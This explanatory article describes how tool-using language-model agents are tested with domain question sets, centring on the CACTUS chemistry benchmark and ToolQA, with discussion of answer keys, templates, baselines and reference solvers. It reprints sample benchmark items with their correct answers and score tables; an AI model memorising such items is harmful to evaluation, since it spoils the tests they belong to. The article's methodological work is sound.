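# Testing tool-using language-model agents with domain question sets

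## Tool-using agents and the question sets that test them

A domain question set is a fixed collection of questions from one field, each with a known correct answer, that developers use to test AI systems. Agents are language models that run in a loop and can call outside programs, such as chemistry calculators or financial databases, before they answer. A developer who has built an agent for chemists gives it every question in the set, compares each reply with the known answer and reports the share that match. These tests are popular largely because they are cheap to repeat. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, describes automated tests as a common measuring instrument that is most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but adds that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

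### Language models and tool calls

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers set its internal parameters by training it on very large bodies of text, after which it can summarise an article or explain a chemical term. Next-token prediction does not guarantee correct arithmetic. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765 or convert a compound's systematic name into its structure, and attributed these failures to next-token prediction.

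Models have become much better at arithmetic since then, but there are other reasons to give them outside programs. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), points out that a model's knowledge stops at its training data and that a model alone has trouble getting current information or acting on other systems. Even a very capable model cannot read a company's private database without a tool that gives it access.

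A tool is a program that fills a gap in a language model's knowledge or abilities. The developer supplies the code, a name and a short description, and specifies what input the code accepts. In *ToxPipe*, an agent for toxicologists, the tools are snippets of Python with descriptions attached. Some take a chemical identifier and return the compound's solubility, molecular weight or associated diseases from a US government database of more than a million chemicals.

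A tool call is text in an agreed format that names one tool and gives its input. The model only writes this request. Ordinary software recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. The answer to a calculation therefore comes from the calculator, provided the model asked for the right calculation and copied the result correctly.

### The agent loop, followed through one question

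*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern that most tool-using agents follow. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting", which researchers had mostly studied separately in language models. At each step, the agent chooses from the union of A, the set of actions available to it, and L, the space of all language. Taking an action in the environment returns an observation. A step in L, called a thought, does not affect the environment and returns no observation. It is only added to the context, which is all the text so far, and the model uses that context to produce its next step. In the paper's question-answering experiments, the agent had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, and finish with an answer.

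*CACTUS* (McNaughton, Ramalaxmi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chemistry agent built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States and the set of questions its developers wrote to test it. One short question from the set, "What is the TPSA of C(CS)O?", illustrates the loop.

The string C(CS)O represents the molecule 2-mercaptoethanol in SMILES, a notation that writes chemical structures as plain text and dates from a 1988 paper by David Weininger. Letters stand for atoms, brackets enclose a branch, and the reader fills in the hydrogen atoms. In this string, the first carbon is bonded to an oxygen and to a branch made of another carbon and a sulphur, which gives a short chain with sulphur at one end and oxygen at the other. Other marks show bonds, so C#C is two carbons joined by a triple bond.

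Topological polar surface area (TPSA) estimates how much of a molecule's surface belongs to polar atoms, chiefly oxygen and nitrogen. Drug chemists use it to judge how easily a compound will cross a cell membrane. The method is called "topological" because it adds up a fixed contribution for each polar group in the structure, without needing a three-dimensional model. Here only the hydroxyl group (OH) contributes, and the total is 20.23 square ångströms.

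The developer's prompt gives the model a list of tools with their descriptions before the question. In the format Bran and colleagues describe, fixed keywords mark each part of the text that follows.

1. The model writes a thought, for example that the question asks for a polar surface area and that one of the tools computes it.
2. After the keyword "Action" it writes the name of the TPSA tool, and after "Action Input" the string C(CS)O. Text generation then pauses.
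3. The surrounding program runs the tool on that string and adds the result, 20.23, after the keyword "Observation".
4. The model continues from the longer text. It can write another thought and call another tool, or, as here, give 20.23 as the final answer.

McNaughton and colleagues write the choice of tool as a function, R(u, T, D) = t, where the agent selects one tool t based on the user's question u, the set of tools T and their descriptions D. The choice therefore depends heavily on the descriptions, and a vague one can lead a good model to choose the wrong tool.

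PNNL's article *New AI Agent Connects Computer Reasoning with Chemistry* (2025) divides the agent's work into interpreting the question, choosing a tool, putting the question into a form the tool accepts, and returning the output. A run can go wrong at any of these steps, sometimes without an error message. For example, if the model drops the last letter of C(CS)O, the string still describes a real molecule, ethanethiol, which lacks the original's hydroxyl group. The tool would then return a different number without warning.

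Harder questions take several turns of the loop, and each observation shapes the next call. Some runs never finish by themselves. Yao and colleagues found a recurring fault in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They stopped runs after seven steps on one question set and five on another.

Their agent learned the pattern from a few worked examples in its prompt. Hu and colleagues describe how developers later trained the skill into the model itself, first on recorded examples of tool use and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. Agents trained in these ways still follow the cycle of call and observation.

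### Items, answer keys and the software that runs the test

To turn the TPSA question into a test, a developer has to store the correct answer with it. The question and its answer together make one item, and the correct answers for all items make up the answer key. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses the term similarly. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it defines a test item as an individual question or problem in an evaluation. The network calls a single attempt at an item a trial.

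A program separate from the agent administers the test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this program the evaluation harness in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The harness supplies the instructions and tools, runs the items, records every step, grades the outputs and adds up the results. Developers can write their own or use existing software such as Inspect or Moonshot, which the network gives as examples of evaluation frameworks. Both come with many public benchmarks installed.

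Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness from the agent harness, the code that makes a model into an agent by handling its inputs and tool calls. In the TPSA example, the agent harness pauses the model's text generation and runs the calculator. The evaluation harness sends in the question, collects the reply and checks it against 20.23.

Anyone who tests an agent tests a model and an agent harness together, as Anthropic notes, so a score of 80 per cent describes the combination. A developer who rewrites the tool descriptions or raises the step limit has changed what is being tested, even if the model stays the same. This is one reason why the network's guidance, written mainly for tests of models alone, treats agents as a case with extra problems, including the design of the surrounding code and the agent's reliability from run to run.

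The evaluation harness also keeps the tool trace, a record of the tools the agent called, their inputs and their results. The final answer is enough to mark an item right or wrong, but a developer has to read the trace to find out why an answer was wrong.

### Why fields write their own sets

An agent built for one field comes with that field's software, and a test that doesn't require the software reveals little about the agent. Even within chemistry and materials research, these agents vary widely. *MatOS* (2026), a paper on an agent system for materials science, lists several, including ChatMOF, which works on metal–organic frameworks (porous crystals built from metal atoms and organic links); LLaMP, which joins a materials database to atomic simulations; and VASPilot, which runs the quantum-mechanical simulation program VASP and restarts calculations that fail. A question about polar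 surface area would not test VASPilot's ability to run VASP or recover from failed calculations.

Bran and colleagues built ChemCrow, one of the first chemistry agents, by connecting GPT-4 to 18 tools for tasks such as planning a synthesis or checking a compound's safety. They found few benchmarks for language models in chemistry and no standard method of evaluation. With expert chemists, they wrote 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical reasoning, and gave each one both to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools. Four chemists then judged every answer on whether its chemistry was correct, how good its reasoning was and how far it completed the task.

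The answers were free text, so they could not be checked against an answer key. Bran and colleagues also tried a language model as the grader. It gave higher scores to GPT-4's fluent, complete-looking answers, while the chemists preferred ChemCrow's, which were more accurate. Bran and colleagues concluded that such a grader could not yet replace experts where facts matter. Graders have improved along with the models, but in 2024 the finding meant that experts still had to grade each new task. A stored numerical answer such as 20.23 can be checked automatically on every run.

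Coscientist, from Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, raised the same difficulty in a different setting. This agent, also built on GPT-4, could search the web, read technical documentation, run code and operate laboratory robots. Its developers showed it on six tasks:

- planning syntheses of known compounds;
- searching hardware documentation;
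- running commands in a remote automated laboratory;
- controlling liquid-handling instruments;
- combining several instruments and data sources on one problem;
- optimising reactions from earlier experimental data.

For the first of these, they took seven compounds and scored each written procedure from 1 to 5, counting any score below 3 as a failure. They acknowledged that the scale was subjective and that two people might score the same procedure differently.

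Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) noted in *ChemToolAgent* that ChemCrow was evaluated on 14 tasks and Coscientist on six, and called such evaluations narrow. The criticism is fair as far as measurement goes. ChemCrow planned and ran the synthesis of an insect repellent on a robotic platform, which establishes that the agent can do this but doesn't show how often it would succeed.

A small set of tasks gives only a rough estimate of an agent's pass rate. If an agent passes 10 of 14 pass-or-fail tasks, or 71 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 45 to 88 per cent, so a rival that passes 12 may be no better. With the same pass rate on 1,000 questions, the interval shrinks to roughly 69 to 74 per cent. The small test is even less reliable than its interval suggests, because the calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of the field's questions,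 while developers choose demonstrations by hand.

Small tests also make it hard to find a weak tool. ChemCrow was tested on fewer tasks than it had tools, and an agent can call several tools in a row for one synthesis task, so a poor final answer does not show which tool was at fault. A developer who wants to know whether the agent has trouble with the TPSA calculator needs many questions that require only that calculator.

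Other groups have since written question sets of very different sizes for their own agents. *SciToolAgent* (2025) introduces SciToolEval, a set of 531 problems for an agent that draws on hundreds of tools from biology, chemistry and materials science. *Argonne's ChemGraph opens quantum chemistry to non-experts, tracks AI model performance* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports 13 benchmark experiments with six tools for ChemGraph, an Argonne National Laboratory agent that runs quantum chemistry simulations from plain-language requests. ChemGraph's creators also keep a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy and cost.

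McNaughton and colleagues divided their questions by type of answer. Qualitative questions have a category as their answer, such as yes or no, true or false, or low or high. For example, the answer to "Does CCON=O pass the blood-brain barrier?" is "yes". Quantitative questions, like the one about TPSA, have a number as their answer. In each of these two sets, the agent has only the tools for that type of question, while a combined set includes both types and makes every tool available for every question. In all three sets, an answer counts only if the agent gets it right without the user having to rephrase the question, and the agent's first-try accuracy is the share of questions that pass. Many demonstrations are judged less strictly. In one of Coscientist's tasks, the agent had to work out which colours were in which wells of a laboratory plate, and it succeeded after the researchers prompted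 it to think through how different colours absorb light, so the run would fail under the first-try rule.

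## A worked case: the thousand chemistry questions of CACTUS

Every question in the CACTUS set calls for one of the agent's ten tools. McNaughton and colleagues described CACTUS in a preprint in May 2024 and in a revised article in *ACS Omega* that October. The article has the fuller account of how they made the questions, and the preprint has a table of their individual runs.

### The ten tools

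All ten tools take a SMILES string and compute a property from the structure it encodes. Five return a number and five return a category. Much of the code comes from RDKit, an open-source Python library for chemistry.

| Tool | Output | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| MolWt | number, 0 or more | molecular weight |
| LogP | any number | how a compound divides between an oily liquid and water |
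| TPSA | number, 0 or more | topological polar surface area |
| QED | number from 0 to 1 | overall resemblance to known drugs |
| SA | number from 1 to 10 | how hard the compound is to make (10 is hardest) |
| BBB Permeant | yes or no | whether the compound crosses from the blood into the brain |
| GI Absorption | low or high | how well the gut absorbs it |
| Druglikeness | true or false | whether it passes Lipinski's rule of five |
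| Brenk Filter | true or false | whether it is free of fragments linked to toxicity or instability |
| PAINS Filter | true or false | whether it is free of fragments that cause false alarms in laboratory tests |

Several of the category tools start from the same quantities as the number tools. Lipinski's rule of five, a 1997 guideline, flags compounds that the gut will probably absorb poorly, such as those heavier than 500 daltons or with a LogP above 5. The two absorption tools use the 2016 BOILED-Egg model, which plots each compound by its polar surface area and LogP. The "white" of the egg covers compounds that the gut absorbs well, and the "yolk" covers those that reach the brain. The Brenk and PAINS filters instead search the structure for unwanted fragments.

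An agent can pass without knowing any of this, because the tool's only input is the SMILES string, which the question supplies. McNaughton and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to find out whether an agent could use existing tools. For the accuracy of the tools themselves, they referred readers to RDKit's documentation and the original publications.

CACTUS uses a ready-made agent from LangChain, an open-source framework for connecting language models to other software. The agent follows the ReAct loop.

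### From 100 molecules to 1,000 questions

McNaughton and colleagues randomly drew 100 compounds from a set of 1,000 taken from PubChem, a public chemical database. They used one question template for each tool, such as "What is the TPSA of ...?", and filled the blank with each compound's SMILES string. This gave 500 qualitative and 500 quantitative questions. The combined set therefore has 1,000 different questions, although the article's abstract refers to "thousands of chemistry questions".

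The 1,000 questions overlap, because each molecule appears ten times and each template 100 times. A model that garbles one long SMILES string can miss ten questions, and one that misreads a template can miss 100. The margin of error on a CACTUS score is therefore probably wider than the usual calculation for 1,000 independent questions gives.

The four example questions in the article concern ethyl nitrite, acetylene, butanal and 2-mercaptoethanol. Each has at most five atoms other than hydrogen, whereas a typical drug has several times as many and therefore a longer string to copy. Four examples are too few to characterise the whole sample, and the article does not explain how the original 1,000 compounds were chosen. The examples do show that a template can produce questions no drug chemist would ask, because it generates the same question for every molecule in the sample. One such question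 is how well the gut absorbs acetylene (C#C), a welding gas.

A script produced the answer key by passing the same SMILES strings straight to the tools, without a language model, and saving the outputs as the expected answers. McNaughton and colleagues did not validate these answers externally, so an answer in CACTUS is correct if it matches the tool's output. Anyone with another list of molecules can easily generate new questions and answers the same way. The project's public repository includes a script that rebuilds the paper's question set.

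### What counted as correct

McNaughton and colleagues marked each answer correct or incorrect. The agent failed a question if its answer was wrong or did not coherently address the question, if it never settled on an answer, or if it could not use the tool properly. A correct answer followed by extra text still passed, although they preferred answers without it and noted that a program could remove it. The article does not specify how far a numeric answer could be from the stored one and still pass.

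Accepting extra text was sensible because small models often keep generating after they have answered. The rule on failed runs is strict, and it does not distinguish between faults that a developer may need to fix differently. For example, one model might call the TPSA calculator with badly formatted input and get an error, while another skips the calculator and invents a number. Both get the same mark, but the first may need only a clearer tool description and the second a different model. McNaughton and colleagues acknowledged that they did not separate tool misuse from plain wrong answers.

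The equal split between tools partly makes up for this, because 100 questions are enough to expose a weak tool. McNaughton and colleagues intended the per-tool scores to guide revisions to the tool descriptions or the prompt.

### Two prompts, six models

McNaughton and colleagues ran the same questions, tools and models with two versions of the agent's prompt, to test whether instructions written for chemistry would help. The minimal prompt was LangChain's default, which states the task and the available tools in general terms, plus the tool descriptions and any special formatting a model expected. For the domain prompt, they rewrote the default to suit chemistry and described the typical steps in answering a chemistry question.

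The preprint's appendix gives these results for the combined set, as percentages of the 1,000 questions. Running times are in minutes.

| Model (developer) | Minimal prompt | Domain prompt | Time, minimal | Time, domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b (Mistral AI) | 88.9 | 97.0 | 45 | 39 |
| Gemma-7b (Google) | 85.0 | 94.7 | 84 | 43 |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 69.3 | 85.4 | 30 | 49 |
| Falcon-7b (Technology Innovation Institute) | 16.8 | 71.6 | 73 | 43 |
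| Llama2-7b (Meta) | 66.3 | 64.3 | 32 | 187 |
| OLMo-1b (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.0 | 52.2 | 51 | 49 |

These scores are now out of date, as the models date from 2023 and early 2024 and were small even then. The "7b" in a name stands for about seven billion parameters, and Phi-2 has 2.7 billion. The published article added Llama3-8b, Phi-3 and Gemini-Pro, a proprietary Google model that the team accessed over the internet. Llama3-8b was among the most accurate open models, along with Gemma-7b and Mistral-7b. Gemini-Pro was very accurate with both prompts, but usage limits greatly slowed its run through the quantitative questions.

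Five of the six models in the table did better with the domain prompt. Mistral-7b's errors fell from 111 to 30 and Gemma-7b's from 150 to 53. The sixth, Llama2-7b, scored two points lower, which is about one standard error and could be chance, but it took almost six times as long. McNaughton and colleagues treated that run as an outlier and left it out of their chart of speed against accuracy. The appendix gives results for a seventh model, MPT-7b, only on the quantitative questions, where its score rose from 41.6 to 71.4 per cent.

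### What the domain prompt changed

The gains of more than 50 points for Falcon-7b and OLMo-1b can hardly come from better chemistry, because the calculators do the chemistry. Without the domain prompt, OLMo-1b failed all 1,000 questions. An agent that answered "yes" to everything would get some right by luck, which suggests that OLMo-1b's runs broke down before they produced a usable answer. With the domain prompt, more than half of them succeeded. The most likely explanation is that a description of the steps helped the model write a tool call in the expected form and then stop with an answer.

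The project's repository supports this reading. McNaughton and colleagues list most of the models there as base models, trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Only Gemma-7b and Phi-3 were instruction-following versions. A base model has more to gain from a prompt that spells out the procedure. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since Mistral-7b was also a base model and scored 88.9 per cent with the minimal prompt.

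The preprint's breakdown of Gemma-7b's scores by tool shows that the domain prompt helped mainly on the qualitative questions and made little difference to the quantitative ones. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports an improvement of about 60 per cent on the drug-likeness questions. If that means 60 percentage points, this one template accounts for about 60 of the 97 extra questions that Gemma-7b got right.

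A possible cause is that, in the combined set, the agent has two tools for judging how drug-like a compound is, and generic instructions give it little help in choosing between them. Druglikeness returns true or false, while QED (quantitative estimate of drug-likeness) returns a number. Gemma-7b scored above 95 per cent with either prompt on the qualitative questions alone, when it had no access to QED.

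The times in the table only partly fit this account. An agent that goes astray usually takes more steps, so a prompt that prevents this should make runs faster as well as more accurate. With the domain prompt, Gemma-7b took half as long and Falcon-7b was also much quicker, but Phi-2 became slower even though its accuracy improved.

Two features of the experiment make the domain-prompt scores harder to interpret. McNaughton and colleagues reported that they needed a specialised prompt for each open model because the models responded to such different styles, so the gap between Mistral-7b's 97 per cent and Gemma-7b's 94.7 per cent reflects the quality of the prompts as well as the models. They also spent a good deal of time adjusting the prompts, and the article does not describe a separate set of questions for doing so. If they used the same questions for tuning and final scoring, the scores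 are probably a little higher than they would be on new molecules.

Hardware affected accuracy much less than the prompt did. Phi-2 scored 93.6 per cent on the quantitative questions on two kinds of data-centre processor and 93.0 per cent on a consumer graphics card, a difference of three questions in 500. The consumer card took about 22 minutes, compared with 12 on the fastest processor. McNaughton and colleagues considered this one of their most interesting results because it meant that a laboratory with modest equipment could run such an agent.

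### The missing runs without tools

The article's abstract reports that CACTUS "significantly outperforms baseline LLMs". Most readers would take this to mean that the same models did worse on the same questions without tools, but the preprint's appendix lists no run without tools (a no-tool baseline). Its 21 runs differ in model, processor, question set and prompt. The figures in the published article also compare prompts, models and hardware. The article's full data are in a supporting file, which McNaughton and colleagues describe as "Comparisons of performance before and after prompting".

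They may have used "baseline" to mean the agent with the minimal prompt. The claim would then be true of most of the models, but it would be about prompts. McNaughton was more direct in PNNL's news article about CACTUS, which quotes him saying that language models alone lack the knowledge or reasoning skills for such questions, though he gave no figures there.

The lack of a baseline without tools matters more for some scores than for others. A small model of 2024 would rarely have produced a correct QED value without a calculator, so the tools must account for much of Mistral-7b's 97 per cent. But half of the combined set is qualitative, and a model can get many of those questions right by guessing, so OLMo-1b's 52.2 per cent is hard to interpret without that baseline.

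The nearest substitute for the missing figures comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*. They wrote 504 multiple-choice questions about six RDKit properties of PubChem compounds, took the answers from RDKit, and gave the questions to six open models. When the models could reason in writing but had no tools, they averaged between 46 and 57 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. With tools, they averaged between 75 and 100 per cent.

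The gain is large, but the models also answered a large share of the questions correctly without tools. These figures don't transfer directly to CACTUS, because its quantitative questions aren't multiple choice and its models were older and mostly smaller. They do suggest that the CACTUS models would have scored well above zero without tools, at least on the qualitative half of the questions.

### Reuse and successors

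CACTUS's tools have had more influence than its questions. *CheMatAgent* (2025), a later agent for chemistry and materials science, has 137 tools from five sources, including all ten CACTUS tools, eight from ChemCrow and 82 from pymatgen, a materials-science library.

The question set seems not to have changed. In January 2025, PNNL planned to connect CACTUS to more tools and build a complete pipeline for discovering small molecules. As of April 2026, the repository had no published releases and still listed the original ten tools. McNaughton and colleagues also warned there that the tools for converting other chemical identifiers into SMILES were not yet working as intended, so users still had to supply the SMILES string.

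Newer tests of chemistry agents require much more than a single calculation. *Crucible* (2026) has 1,078 tasks, about as many as CACTUS, but they come from 18 published datasets and range from molecular design and synthesis planning to the analysis of products. Agents have 75 tools, and in some tasks they control a simulated liquid-handling robot or choose the conditions for the next experiment and receive the published measurement. The agents struggled most with synthesis planning and this kind of step-by-step optimisation. They also often submitted chemically invalid results after their tools had run without error. In CACTUS, an agent that calls the right tool on the right molecule only has to repeat the output.

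## Writing the questions and computing the correct answers

Each CACTUS question contains a SMILES string, and the tool computes the answer from it. Many other agents must look up facts in a company's records or a scientific database, so a test for them needs data as well as questions. The developer chooses the data, writes questions about them, computes the answers, checks the items and then freezes the set so that later scores stay comparable.

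*ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes these steps in unusual detail. Its question set, also called ToolQA, has 1,530 questions in eight domains. The agent has 13 tools, including a calculator, a table filter, text search, and interpreters for Python and the database language SQL. The 800 easy questions mostly ask for one piece of information, while the 730 hard ones require comparing several pieces or calculating with them.

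### Choosing the data

A model can answer a question without a tool if it remembers the answer, so Zhuang and colleagues wanted data that overlapped as little as possible with the models' training text. The data also had to contain facts tied to a particular time, place or person, which a model could not work out by reasoning. The tools had to give access to all the information needed to answer correctly.

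The table lists what they chose. The figures in brackets count the templates behind each group of questions.

| Domain | Data | Size | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | US flight records | 4,078,318 | 100 (10) | 100 (10) |
| Coffee | daily coffee prices | 5,746 | 100 (8) | 130 (13) |
| Yelp | business listings | 150,346 | 100 (11) | 100 (10) |
| Airbnb | rental listings | 102,599 | 100 (10) | 100 (10) |
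| DBLP | graph of authors and papers | 553,320 | 100 (10) | 100 (10) |
| SciREX | scientific papers | 438 | 100 (1) | 100 (4) |
| Agenda | invented diary entries | 10,000 | 100 (5) | 100 (5) |
| GSM8K | mathematics word problems | not given | 100 (none) | none |

The domains meet the conditions to different degrees. ChatGPT generated the fictional diary entries, so no model could have read them beforehand. Zhuang and colleagues picked Flights and Coffee because they contained information newer than the models' training data, although some Coffee questions are about prices in 2009.

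One question set includes problems from GSM8K, a public set of word problems, but only those that ChatGPT had answered wrongly. In a later test without tools, ChatGPT got 26 per cent of them right. A model's answers vary from run to run, so it may fail once on a problem that it often solves. A developer who selects questions by a model's failures should therefore run the model several times on each question.

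Flight records from 2022 were recent for the models of early 2023, but a later model may have trained on them, and Zhuang and colleagues published their data on GitHub. So the check for memorised answers has to be repeated with every new model.

### From a template to a question

Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT draft question templates from samples of the data, and people kept only those that a model could not answer from memory but could answer from the data. This left 55 easy and 62 hard templates. They combined the two methods because experts write good questions slowly, while a model working alone is fast but writes some questions that the data cannot answer and others that are too easy to need a tool.

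One question template asks whether the flight from {Origin} to {Dest} on {Date} "got canceled or diverted". A program fills the blanks with values from the flight table, such as LAX (Los Angeles), MDW (Chicago Midway) and 01/09/22. Taking all the values from one row is safest, because a random combination could produce a route that no airline flew that day.

Using templates saves a lot of work, since people have to read only 117 templates instead of 1,430 questions. (The GSM8K problems have no templates.) But a badly worded template spoils every question made from it, and questions from the same template are not independent, as in CACTUS. All 100 easy SciREX questions come from a single template, so an agent's score on them mostly reflects how well it handles one kind of request.

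A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information a set of questions built from templates gives. If n questions come in groups of m, they give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions, where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). ToolQA has about 12 questions per template. If ρ were 0.3, its 1,430 template questions would give about as much information as 330 independent ones.

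The margin of error should allow for similarities between questions built from the same template. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests 11 models on tasks built from 47 templates, does this by drawing 47 templates at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score from their tasks. It does this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

### Computing the answer key

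To compute the answers, Zhuang and colleagues wrote an operator for each tool, meaning a Python function that does the same job. For each template they also wrote a tool chain, which specifies the operators to run and their order. The chain for the flight question has three steps:

1. The database loader opens the flight table.
2. The data filter keeps the rows that match LAX, MDW and 01/09/22.
3. The get-value function reads whether the flight was cancelled or diverted, and the program stores the result as the correct answer.

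The program puts the airports and the date into the question and passes the same values to the chain, so no language model has to interpret the question and possibly misread it. Hard questions work the same way with longer chains, such as one that filters the coffee table to a range of dates and then finds the highest price.

The main weakness is that a question's wording may not match the code that computes its answer. *CompSkill* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the original ToolQA programs to generate 332 new questions for a study of how agents choose instructions. It had to correct five such mismatches in the Flights templates, which would have marked correct answers wrong.

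### ToolQA scores from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, ChatGPT without tools answered 5.6 per cent of the easy questions and 2.0 per cent of the hard ones. The best agents used the ReAct loop, scoring 43.1 per cent on the easy questions with GPT-3 and 8.2 per cent on the hard ones with GPT-3.5.

Most newer results cover only some of the domains. *Reason-Plan-ReAct* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2025) ran open-weight reasoning models on five of them. Shen and colleagues used 332 of the questions from four databases (Flights, Coffee, Yelp and Airbnb) and reused the ReAct agent that Zhuang and colleagues released. The table compares results on those four databases, in per cent. The first three rows average the four databases, and the 2025 row also averages four models.

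| Agent | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Zhuang and colleagues) | 63 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 (Zhuang and colleagues) | 56 | 9 |
| Four open-weight models, 2025 (Molinari and Ciravegna) | 57 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, 2026 (Shen and colleagues) | 86 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 (Shen and colleagues) | 87 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6-luna with a written guide | 90 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a written guide | 91 | 67 |

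The 2026 models ran with low reasoning effort, and stronger models are available, so the best current agents would probably score higher. Even with these limits, success on the hard questions has roughly quadrupled since 2023 with the same kind of agent.

The last two rows suggest that some of the remaining errors are not failures of reasoning. In these runs, a retrieval system gave the agent one document from a library of 785, usually a guide to the right database. With this help, GPT-5.6-luna's score on all the Coffee questions rose from 52 to 92 per cent. One of the Coffee guides explains how to compute a change over a range of dates and how to format the answers. Without the guide, an agent has to guess these conventions, and a reasonable guess can still differ from the answer key.

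SciREX has a more basic fault. Shen and colleagues tested it separately, and the two models answered only 10 and 8 of 104 questions without a guide, and 4 and 7 with the correct guide. The search tool cuts its results short, and placeholders replace the papers' tables. If the answers were in the missing tables, these questions break the rule that the tools must reach everything a correct answer requires, and a better model wouldn't help much.

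### Other sources of questions

Specialists can write the questions themselves, as Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did for the US electricity market in *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* People with doctoral-level training and careers in energy consulting and engineering wrote 243 tasks, about a sixth as many as ToolQA has. They include tasks that a template would be unlikely to produce, such as one on how much a four-hour battery in west Texas can cost per megawatt and still earn a 13 per cent return over 15 years. The question specifies the battery's efficiency, its wear costs, the range of charge allowed and the years of price data, because each of these changes the answer.

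Expert questions are slow to write and often have answers in several parts. For some tasks, Akinpelu and colleagues had a model extract up to five key facts from the expert's answer, and experts then reviewed and corrected them. Correct answers in the set may also change over time, however carefully the questions are written. The agents query live market services, and one question refers to the "latest" manual of California's grid operator, so its correct answer may change when the operator revises the manual.

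Hired annotators cost less than specialists but make clerical errors. *RepLiQA* (2024) presents questions about documents that models have not seen, with annotations supplied by a contractor. The paper reports an "off by one" shift in the annotations, several spellings of the same topic, and inconsistent short answers to questions that the documents could not answer. An automatic grader would count some of these mistakes against the model.

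Having a model write whole questions, instead of using templates, shifts most of the work from writing to checking. *Quality Matters* (2024) reports an automated check of ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, two collections of synthetic examples for training models to use tools. In each, more than a third of the examples had tool inputs that did not correctly match the request. ToolBench was worse overall, probably because it used real programs with unclear documentation and its requests needed up to five calls. Today's models write better questions than those of 2023, but the questions still need checking. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark on conflicts between a model's memory and its tools, went through at least seven quality-control passes, and the seventh still turned up 24 items whose "verified" answers were wrong.

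Questions from real users show what people ask, including vague requests that an expert would make more precise. They are easy to collect once an agent is in use, but someone has to remove private details and work out each answer. Many have no single answer because the user didn't say which year or database they meant. Akinpelu and colleagues imitated this vagueness by writing some tasks in two versions, one that names the information source and one that leaves it out.

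Questions reused from existing exams and question sets come with answers. In *SCIAGENT*, Ma, Gou and colleagues (2024) built SciToolBench from two published sets, TheoremQA and SciBench. It has 856 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance, and electrical engineering and computer science. Most of the new work was building the tools. GPT-4 and human annotators produced 2,446 Python functions, such as one for Coulomb's law and one for the pressure of a van der Waals gas. The questions need 1,103 of these functions, and the other 1,343 make it harder to choose the right ones.

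A function written for one question can amount to that question's solution. Ma and colleagues tried to avoid this by making their functions general, and more than 500 of them apply to at least two questions. Each question needs about 1.5 functions on average.

Models can answer many borrowed questions without tools. GPT-4 scored 49.5 per cent on SciToolBench without the functions and 66.2 per cent with them. The gain ranged from about 10 points in mathematics to 45 in electrical engineering and computer science. Reported alone, the 66.2 per cent would mostly measure what GPT-4 could do without the functions.

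### Checking the items

The most useful check is a reference solver, a program that answers every question by the intended route, using the agent's own tools and the same grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes such a solver in its checklist for agent tests. The solver must score 100 per cent. A lower score means there is a fault in the tools, the answer key or the grader, and an agent that does everything right would lose marks too. A solver limited to the SciREX search tool would have shown any answers the tool could not reach.

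A solver can get a perfect score against a wrong answer key if it repeats the key's mistakes. A solver built from the same code as the faulty Flights templates would have done this. CACTUS has the same weakness because its key came from the agent's own tools. Someone who has not seen the code should therefore answer a few questions from each template using only the wording. For ToolQA, two questions per template would mean answering 234 questions by hand.

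The developer also needs a no-tool baseline to show that the questions require the tools. ToolQA passed this test in 2023, and SciToolBench largely failed it. In the *ToolFailBench* tasks that require a tool (Soni, 2026), the tool returns a value that the model wouldn't guess, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model used the result.

Soni also included control tasks, which have tools attached but can be answered without using them. Without control tasks, an agent that calls a tool for everything would lose no points. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, differed by 89 percentage points on the control tasks.

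Each question should have one defensible answer, and the flight question may not. An airline can fly from Los Angeles to Chicago several times a day, so the filter may return one cancelled flight and three that left as planned. The date is also ambiguous, since 01/09/22 means 9 January to an American and 1 September to a European. A program can catch the first problem by rejecting any question whose filter returns more than one row. Other ToolQA questions avoid it by giving the flight number.

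A calculation can be ambiguous even when the data are clear. RDKit gives 2-mercaptoethanol a TPSA of 20.23 because it leaves out sulphur by default, but about 59 with the option that includes sulphur. A chemist could defend either value, so the question has to name the convention or the program.

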